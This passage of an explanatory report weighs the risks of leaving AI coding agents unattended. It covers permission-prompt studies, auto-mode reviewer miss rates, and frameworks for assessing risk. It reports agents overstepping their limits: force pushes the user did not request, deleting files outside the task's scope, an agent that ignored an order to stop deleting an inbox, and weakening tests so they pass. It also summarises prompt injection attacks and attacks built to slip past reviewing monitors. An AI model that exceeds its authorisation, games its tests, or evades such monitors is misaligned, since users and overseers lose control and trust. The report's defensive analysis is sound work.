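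The attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. If attacks transfer best between related models, this made the test harder for Claude. But nobody adapted the attacks to the models being tested, which a determined attacker would do.

The results are for Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. OpenAI had already updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August. In September, OpenAI released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and called the model behind 5.1 its most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

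### Attacks that succeeded elsewhere

Other tests of the same Claude models found some successful attacks. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in auto mode in the Trajectory Labs tests, but it was vulnerable to a different one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in an open-source library. When a user asked Claude Code or Codex to review the library with automated approval on, the agent could run malicious code. The attack worked with several models, including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Developers often ask an agent for such a review because they don't trust the library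 yet.

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80% of the time against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) at first discussed it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the agent never obeyed planted instructions. The agent ran harmful code because it misjudged the files around it. The attack doesn't contradict the zero in Anthropic's table, because that figure doesn't cover attacks of this kind. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

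### What changes when nobody is watching

Running unattended doesn't change what the agent can access or how easily the model is fooled. The developer loses the chance to refuse a harmful action, but a developer who is watching is unlikely to catch it. Testers in an experiment by Anthropic caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and an attacker can choose a command that looks like an ordinary installation. Meta also warns that its rule can fail if the supervising user confirms actions without reading them.

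Unattended agents may give attackers more opportunities, though. An agent that works through the night can read far more outside text than one whose user has to approve each step, and repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

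The developer also reacts later to an attack when the agent runs unattended. Someone at the computer may notice an unfamiliar package or a strange connection within minutes and cancel the keys the agent could reach. If an attacker steals those keys at two in the morning, the attacker may have until morning to use them, unless the keys expire first.

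## Does asking for permission make an agent safer?

A permission prompt stops a dangerous action only if the person answering it notices the danger and refuses. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked nearly nine in ten of the same commands, though it does much worse when the user's request is vague.

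### The case for asking

Wang and colleagues argue that users have to take part in an agent's security decisions because only they know what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves open whether the agent may upgrade a library or restart a server. No model, however capable, can reliably work out a preference that the user never expressed. A permission prompt lets the user express that preference when it matters.

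If a second model, rather than a person, must approve the agent's actions, an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the second model in the same way. A person can be deceived too, but usually in other ways.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during a run. They took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience not to rely on a model alone. That evidence is weaker now that Claude Code has a model approve most actions by default, but the change doesn't affect the argument about missing information.

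Permission prompts are also more reliable than a written instruction to ask first, because the harness blocks the command until somebody answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

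The main drawback of permission prompts for long tasks is that a developer can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for approval, a problem that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. Many developers have responded by switching to bypass mode.

### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

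The approval rate alone can't show whether people review requests carefully, because most requests are for harmless commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and somebody who never read them would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, which Claude Code can write to describe how it intends to do a task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are willing to say no to the agent. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject one only because they prefer a different design.

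Developers seem to watch more closely for an agent heading the wrong way than for risky commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. When asked why they step in during a run, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. But risky commands may simply be less common than misunderstandings.

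Developers in the survey also reported how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 21% often did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet, outside APIs or connected tools. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one of the seven types.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because it happens after the commands have run.

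Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may be more likely to see something go wrong, so the gap doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

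The survey has some weaknesses. Approving a command without close review can be reasonable in a container with nothing valuable inside. The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions, and discarded most of the rest because respondents had finished too quickly to have answered carefully.

Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many, would explain much of this behaviour. Wang and colleagues compare it with browser warnings about insecure connections, which users click through more than 90% of the time. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from these prompts. At 100 prompts a day, with one in 1,000 dangerous, a developer would see a dangerous request about once every two working weeks, and by then would be used to approving after about a thousand harmless ones.

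### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic tested how well people spot dangerous permission requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands.

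| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more dangerous commands, and that person would have had to review every command that auto mode allowed.

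Testers were also worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed, blocking 5% of them compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, not six. The commands that auto mode misses apparently tend to look harmless to people too, so a person is a weaker backup than the 13.6% suggests.

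Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop fits approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue built up during the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough to make them good reviewers.

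These rates are hard to apply to ordinary work because the setting was artificial. The testers were paid to work in a borrowed environment, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known what was normal there. Most developers would probably look more closely at a command that deletes their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. To match auto mode, developers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers at catching these commands.

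Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It doesn't say how many different commands the study used, how it chose them, or how many harmless ones the testers and auto mode blocked. The last number matters because a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### What auto mode checks

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without approval from the reviewing model. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because developers can review those edits later in Git. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

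The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and the second decision replaces the first.

The reviewing model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade it to approve an action. It also withholds the results of earlier commands, because these could contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a numbered job that the user never mentioned, the reviewing model has no record showing whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

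Anthropic published the first error rates in March 2026.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. A needless block is usually a minor problem, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way.

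The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the model treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

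Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers can combine auto mode with manual review by writing rules that forbid an action or always require a permission prompt for it. These rules apply before auto mode's reviewing model decides.

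Auto mode has improved since March. Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks designed to get past the reviewing model. After Anthropic gave the model more information about the project and where data may go, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known cases.

### Harm in real sessions

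Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that allow this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

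This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but the two groups may have been doing different work. Developers working on production systems may prefer to approve each action themselves, and their mistakes would do more damage in either mode. The percentages are also out of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, a smaller percentage of its flagged sessions would be harmful even if auto mode were no safer. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence than the experiment that auto mode prevents harm.

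*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate of 81%.

### When the request leaves out the limits

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains much of that result. The researchers ran newer versions of three harnesses on the same 128 tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and the agent tried to delete someone else's.

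The reviewing model approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). The Claude Code figure is particularly uncertain, because the number approved ranged from 10 to 16 across repeated checks of the same 24 actions. A stronger reviewing model caught no more of the actions in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code it seemed to help only because it refused to answer, which the harness treats as a block.

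In 132 of the 143 cases, the reviewing models could not have known the rule that made the action out of scope, because it appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which environment. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the models blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

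These results support Wang and colleagues' argument that only the user can supply some of the information, and they suggest that an agent should ask for it before starting work. A single question about whose files to delete would have settled the matter. A prompt in the middle of the run might show only a command with a file number, which the user could easily approve by mistake.

Stating the limits will help less in real requests than it did in the study. The sentences added in the study came from the answer key, so they covered every relevant limit. A developer writing from memory will leave some out. Some errors remained even with the limits stated. In one set of repeated checks, Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and still approved 16 of them.

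### Rules written in advance

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan compared this approach with two others in August 2026. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

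One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
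| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group asked to approve every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the model's group did not.

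The main reason is that participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the tasks required.

People also approved actions they had earlier said they would never want. Before the simulated day, participants judged some examples of what the assistant might do. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example and later saw the same action in a prompt. They approved it in 24 of those cases. The reason can't be determined from the study, but a specific request for something that looks useful may be harder to refuse than an abstract one.

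The second group's results also depended heavily on what happened after the model spotted a problem. The model correctly flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants made the final decision and approved 46% of them. If the system had refused every flagged action, as auto mode normally does, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

Developers may do better with rules than Yan's participants did. The simulated day took a few minutes, and nobody's money or data was at risk. The four categories were also very broad, so a "never" rule for deletion would have blocked useful deletions too. In a coding harness, a developer can forbid something as specific as a force push, which most tasks don't need. But writing enough specific rules is hard. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model wrote only about 71% of the rules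 needed.

### Judging what a command does

A person or model reviewing a shell command such as `cargo build` can't tell from its text what effects it will have. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs the command first and then decides whether to approve it.

Caper saves the state of the container the agent works in, disconnects the network and runs the command while recording what it does. It then writes a short report of the files the command changed, the passwords it read and the connections it tried to make. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the command's output. If not, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

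The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which doing what the user asks can cause harm. The second, which they built themselves, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| System | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, hidden damage | Hidden-damage tasks completed safely | Harmless versions blocked |
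|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a simpler harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The two Claude Code rows give the fairest comparison, because only the approval method differs. But the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent in both, so the figures for auto mode don't describe Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. The second benchmark also favours Caper, because all the harm in it is hidden in code that the command runs.

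Caper's advantage comes from the report, not from being stricter. When the same model had only the conversation and the command, without the report, 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks ended in harm and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. It treated almost any unfamiliar script as suspect. With the report, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

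Something other than the agent also has to make the decision, before the changes take effect. YoloFS shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the damage, but in the same tests, 35.3% of the hidden-damage tasks still ended with damage.

Nobody has tested whether people would make better decisions with a report like Caper's, but it would at least give them something to judge. In one task, the command `make migrate` was exactly the database migration the user had requested, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB because the tool had also deleted three tables. A developer who saw only the command would have had no reason to refuse.

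Caper is fast and cheap enough for ordinary use. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and running an allowed command in the container added about half a second. A SABER task cost about two cents with Caper, compared with less than one cent without approval. But agents completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper than without approval, 48.6% compared with 57.4%, partly because they stopped or declined more often.

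The method works only for effects that Caper can reverse. Caper has to keep the network off during the trial run, because a request that reaches an outside service takes effect before the model can judge it. If PocketOS's agent had been using Caper, its request to delete the production volume would not have reached Railway during the trial. The report would have listed an attempted connection, but it couldn't have shown that the volume held the company's live database.

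## How can a team judge whether a task is safe to leave running?

A team can usually work out the worst thing an agent could do during a task, but not how likely it is, because nobody has reliable failure rates for ordinary work. It therefore makes sense to consider the possible damage first. If the worst action is easy to reverse, the team can leave the agent unattended without knowing its error rate. Otherwise, the team should remove the access that makes the action possible or have someone supervise the agent.

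### Five questions about the task

The assessment starts with a list of what the agent can reach. Vyskočil and colleagues distinguish five areas: the developer's own machine, the container, the shared code repository, the model provider and the rest of the internet. An agent with enough rights in the repository could change the team's membership or publish a release, as well as change the code. For each area, the team notes which logins the agent has. A list written from memory will leave out forgotten tokens, so someone should open a shell in the agent's environment and look for them.

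The team then names the worst single action the agent could take in each area, even if the task gives it no reason to. At PocketOS, the task concerned only the staging environment, but the worst action the agent could take was deleting the production volume.

The team should work out whether it could undo what the agent does, who would do it, how long it would take and what would still be missing afterwards. It should rely on a backup only if somebody has successfully restored from it.

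The team also has to estimate how soon someone would notice a mistake. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour and an agent corrupts the order table at 2 a.m. If someone notices at once, they can restore the table and lose almost nothing, but if nobody notices until 8 a.m., they will have about 1,200 later orders to reconstruct.

Finally, the team asks who else would be hurt if the task went wrong. Developers can reasonably risk losing an afternoon of their own work, but customers whose records might be deleted haven't agreed to that risk.

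### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that one action does harm. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action among n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, a run of 500 actions has a 0.5% chance of including a harmful action. A developer who judges each run separately will find that risk acceptable every time, but 200 such runs a year add up to 100,000 actions, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 63%.

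This formula treats a lost scratch file and a lost database alike. To include the size of the loss, the team can calculate

expected loss = dangerous attempts × share that safeguards miss × damage per missed attempt

The numbers in the following example are invented. They describe one year for the team with 100,000 actions.

| | Loss of uncommitted work | Loss of the production database and its backups |
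|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts per year | 100 | 0.1 (one in ten years) |
| Share that safeguards miss | 20% | 20% |
| Damage each time | $200 | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $4,000 | $40,000 |

The team loses some work about 20 times a year and its database about once in 50 years, but losing the database accounts for about 91% of the expected loss. In 98 years out of 100, the team would see only the small losses and could easily conclude that the agent's mistakes cost $4,000 a year.

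If the safeguards missed half as many attempts, the total would fall from $44,000 to $22,000. An independent backup that reduced the damage from a lost database to $20,000 would bring the total down to $4,400. Better checking would achieve the same only if the safeguards missed no more than 2% of attempts, and auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Taking away the agent's production login would remove the $40,000.

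The 0.1 is the least reliable number in the table. Even if the team saw no attempt on the database in its 100,000 actions, the true rate could be much higher than one in a million, so a year without an attempt is weak evidence about rare disasters. The highest rate that would still produce no attempts 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n, or 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the expected loss from the database would be $1.2 million a year.

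An average also doesn't show whether the team could survive a large loss. A company with $500,000 in the bank can't pay for a $2 million mistake, however rarely it happens. The team needs a firm rule that the agent must not be able to cause a loss of that size.

### Why mistakes come in groups

The first formula assumes that the outcomes of actions are independent. But actions in the same run share settings, credentials and a transcript, so a single error, such as the wrong database in a settings file, can make many of them go wrong.

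If one action in 1,000 is harmful on average, and harmful actions occur independently, 9.5% of 100-action runs would include at least one. But the same average could come from a wrong setting that affects 1% of runs and makes one action in ten harmful in those runs. Only about 1% of runs would then include any harm, with around ten harmful actions in each. A team that assumed independence would therefore expect harmful runs to be more frequent and less severe than they are.

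Expected loss doesn't depend on independence in this way, because the average number of harmful actions is the same in both cases. But multiplying the three averages works only if the attempts that get past the safeguards are no more damaging than the ones that don't, so the team should calculate each kind of harm separately, as in the table. It also can't multiply the miss rates of two safeguards, because people and auto mode tend to miss the same commands. The arithmetic fits prompt injection worst, because an attacker who finds one working attack will repeat it.

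### Three tasks compared

| | Writing tests in a disposable container | Upgrading dependencies with network access | Migrating a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | A copy of the project and the model provider | The same, plus package registries | Live customer data |
| Worst single action | Writing tests that hide a bug | Installing a package that steals a credential | Deleting or corrupting customer records |
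| Can the team undo it? | Yes, by discarding the copy | No, it can only replace the credential | Only from a backup, without later changes |
| When would anyone notice? | At code review, if the reviewer is careful | Perhaps only when the thief uses the credential | Within minutes for a missing table, perhaps weeks for wrong values |
| Who else could be hurt? | Nobody, unless the team merges the tests | Users, if the team releases the package | Customers |
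| Leave it running? | Yes | Yes, if there is nothing to steal | Only for a rehearsal on a copy |

#### Writing tests

Before leaving the agent unattended, the developer should give it a copy of the project instead of the real folder and check that the copy contains no passwords. The agent should run in a container with limits on memory and running time and no access to the host's Docker daemon. The container's only network connection should be to the model provider, through a proxy that keeps the API key outside the container. A spending cap should limit how much the agent can spend.

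With these in place, the developer loses only one night's work even if the agent deletes everything it has access to. The main risk is merging the agent's changes the next morning, because it may have weakened an existing test or changed the program to make a test pass. Somebody has to read the changes before merging them. One useful check is to break the program deliberately and see whether the new tests fail.

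#### Upgrading dependencies

An upgrade runs code that strangers have just published. Vyskočil and colleagues cite 2026 attacks on Mistral AI's client library and LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The LiteLLM attackers tried to steal the key for the model provider, which may be present even in an otherwise empty container.

The developer therefore needs the same container as before, with the model key outside it and network access only to the necessary package registries. The team can also set the package manager to ignore versions less than a week old, which gives other people time to discover a malicious release. But urgent security fixes then arrive late unless somebody makes an exception.

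The container doesn't protect the build server. When the agent pushes its branch, an automated build may install the same packages on a machine that holds deployment keys. Either that build has to run without secrets, or somebody has to approve the branch before the build starts. Keeping secrets out of the build is safer, because a reviewer who sees only a changed version number can't tell whether the package is malicious.

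#### Migrating the database

No safeguard in the table makes the migration itself a good job for an unattended agent, but most of the work happens before anyone touches the live system. The agent can write the migration overnight and rehearse it on a restored copy of the latest backup, which also confirms that the backup works. It can then compare record counts before and after, and practise reversing the change.

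Before leaving, the developer has to make sure the agent has no production login and can't release code that would run the migration. The copy contains real customer data, so the team should also mask the personal details or cut off the agent's internet access.

A person then reviews the rehearsal, takes a fresh backup and starts the migration. If it has to run at 3 a.m., when few customers are online, a fixed script can run it. The script should stop at the first unexpected result, and somebody should be on call. An agent would be a worse choice because it might respond to an error by trying something nobody has rehearsed.

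### From capabilities to controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the most detailed published method of this kind, the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework. It is designed for organisations that have to assess many different agents. The framework uses capabilities, which are things the system can do on its own, such as running code or managing files. It doesn't use individual tools because there are too many of them, they change too quickly, and one tool can allow many kinds of action.

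The organisation first lists the system's capabilities, its components (the model, tools, instructions and memory) and its design, including access rights and monitoring. It then looks up the associated risks in a register. Each risk combines one of these elements with a type of failure and the resulting harm. The failure may come from the agent, an outsider's manipulation or a faulty tool. For example, an agent that manages files may delete a database table by mistake, damaging data and the application that uses it.

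Next, the organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Risks that reach its chosen thresholds need controls. For unintended deletion, the register recommends three:

| Control | Level |
|---|---|
| Keep old versions or delay permanent deletion | 0, mandatory |
| Give no write access unless strictly necessary | 1, adopt or adapt |
| Require human approval for destructive changes | 1, adopt or adapt |

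Making recovery mandatory and approval adaptable is consistent with the arithmetic above. The controls for running code are harder to reconcile with unattended work. One mandatory control is isolation with the network blocked by default, which suits the test-writing task. Another is review of all agent-generated code before it runs, which, taken literally, would mean no coding agent could be left alone. A third is a list of forbidden commands, which agents can get around.

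Khoo and colleagues assess the risks of an invented product called Vibe Coder, which builds web applications from plain-language requests and places them in a staging environment. Of the 48 risks that apply to it, 25 reach the company's thresholds. They score database deletion 3 for impact, because the applications are never used in production, and 4 for likelihood, because Replit's agent had deleted a database. But they also describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another assessor could easily have chosen 2 for likelihood, which would have removed the risk from the 25.

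The thresholds can also exclude the most serious losses. In the Vibe Coder example, a risk counts as relevant only if it scores at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. A team that gave the loss of its production database 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood would not have to add controls for it, although that loss outweighed everything else in the invented example above. A five-point scale also can't show that one loss is 10,000 times as large as another. To avoid missing such losses, teams that use the framework could treat every irreversible loss with the highest impact score as relevant, whatever its likelihood.

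The framework's register helps teams find risks they might otherwise forget. But Khoo and colleagues state that it has not been evaluated empirically, so nobody knows whether teams that follow it have fewer accidents.

### OWASP and government guidance

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists the ten main risks for AI agents and links them to known incidents and attacks. For instance, it classifies the attack on Amazon's Q assistant as tool misuse. A separate category covers agents that use leaked credentials to act beyond their intended scope. The list helps a team identify the worst action an agent could take, but it doesn't include probabilities.

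According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the guidance also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. This limits the decisions an agent can make as well as its access. In the migration task, the agent may need every permission on the rehearsal copy, but it doesn't need to decide when the real migration starts.

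In May 2026, six government agencies from five countries published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, TechInformed reports. In a passage quoted by the software company TinyFish, the guidance recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods for evaluating agents mature. The approach here is similar, but the guidance is general and leaves each team to decide what counts as low risk.

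More specific US guidance is still unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated in October 2026, lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only version with a published outline is for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify.

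NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about agent security early in 2026. Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk that the request was limited to agents that can make "persistent changes" outside themselves, and that it asked about least privilege and ways of rolling back changes. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reported that most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. These documents record opinions about what would help and don't test the proposed safeguards.

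### A policy in daily use

Such principles can be built into an agent's settings, as in PegasusAI Studio, a web platform where coding agents help scientists build and run workflows (chains of computing jobs) on shared clusters. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes changes but needs permission for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it would act without confirmation.

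| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, documentation and run status | No approval |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data folders | No approval |
| Writing anywhere else in the home directory | Always ask |
| Submitting a workflow to the cluster | Always ask, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands |

The rule for the home directory stops an agent from freely editing its own configuration or the shell's startup file, which might let it change its own permissions. A mistake can start using shared computers once a workflow is submitted, so one prompt before submission covers many jobs. In one case, a workflow to reconstruct black hole images had failed twice. The agent found that some container images were missing and rebuilt them with the user's approval. The next run completed all 55 jobs, less than an hour after the first failure.

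The agent works under the user's identity, so the cluster's records show whose agent submitted each job, and the agent can't exceed that user's rights. But those rights may be broader than the task requires. The policy also classifies file edits by location, which doesn't reliably show whether an edit can be undone. A data folder may hold the only copy of an experiment's measurements, and the agent can change it without asking. A team that copies this policy should back up such data first.

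Studio can also help people notice a problem sooner. It flags a step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. The developers added this after a download that normally took seconds tied up a machine for 40 minutes while the run page showed no failure.

Most of Studio's users so far have been its own developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. Thareja and colleagues chose the case studies themselves and made no controlled comparison. The cases show that the approval rules work technically, but not how much harm they prevent.

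The developers want evidence that a class of action succeeds without human correction before they move it to autopilot, and they haven't moved any yet. Studio records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it, but it had collected no answers when the paper appeared. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much damage a failure could do. By the same calculation as before, about 300 consecutive successes would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 resubmissions go wrong. That may be enough when a failure wastes an hour of computing. For an action that could destroy irreplaceable data, a team might want fewer than one failure in a million, which would take about three million consecutive successes to establish.
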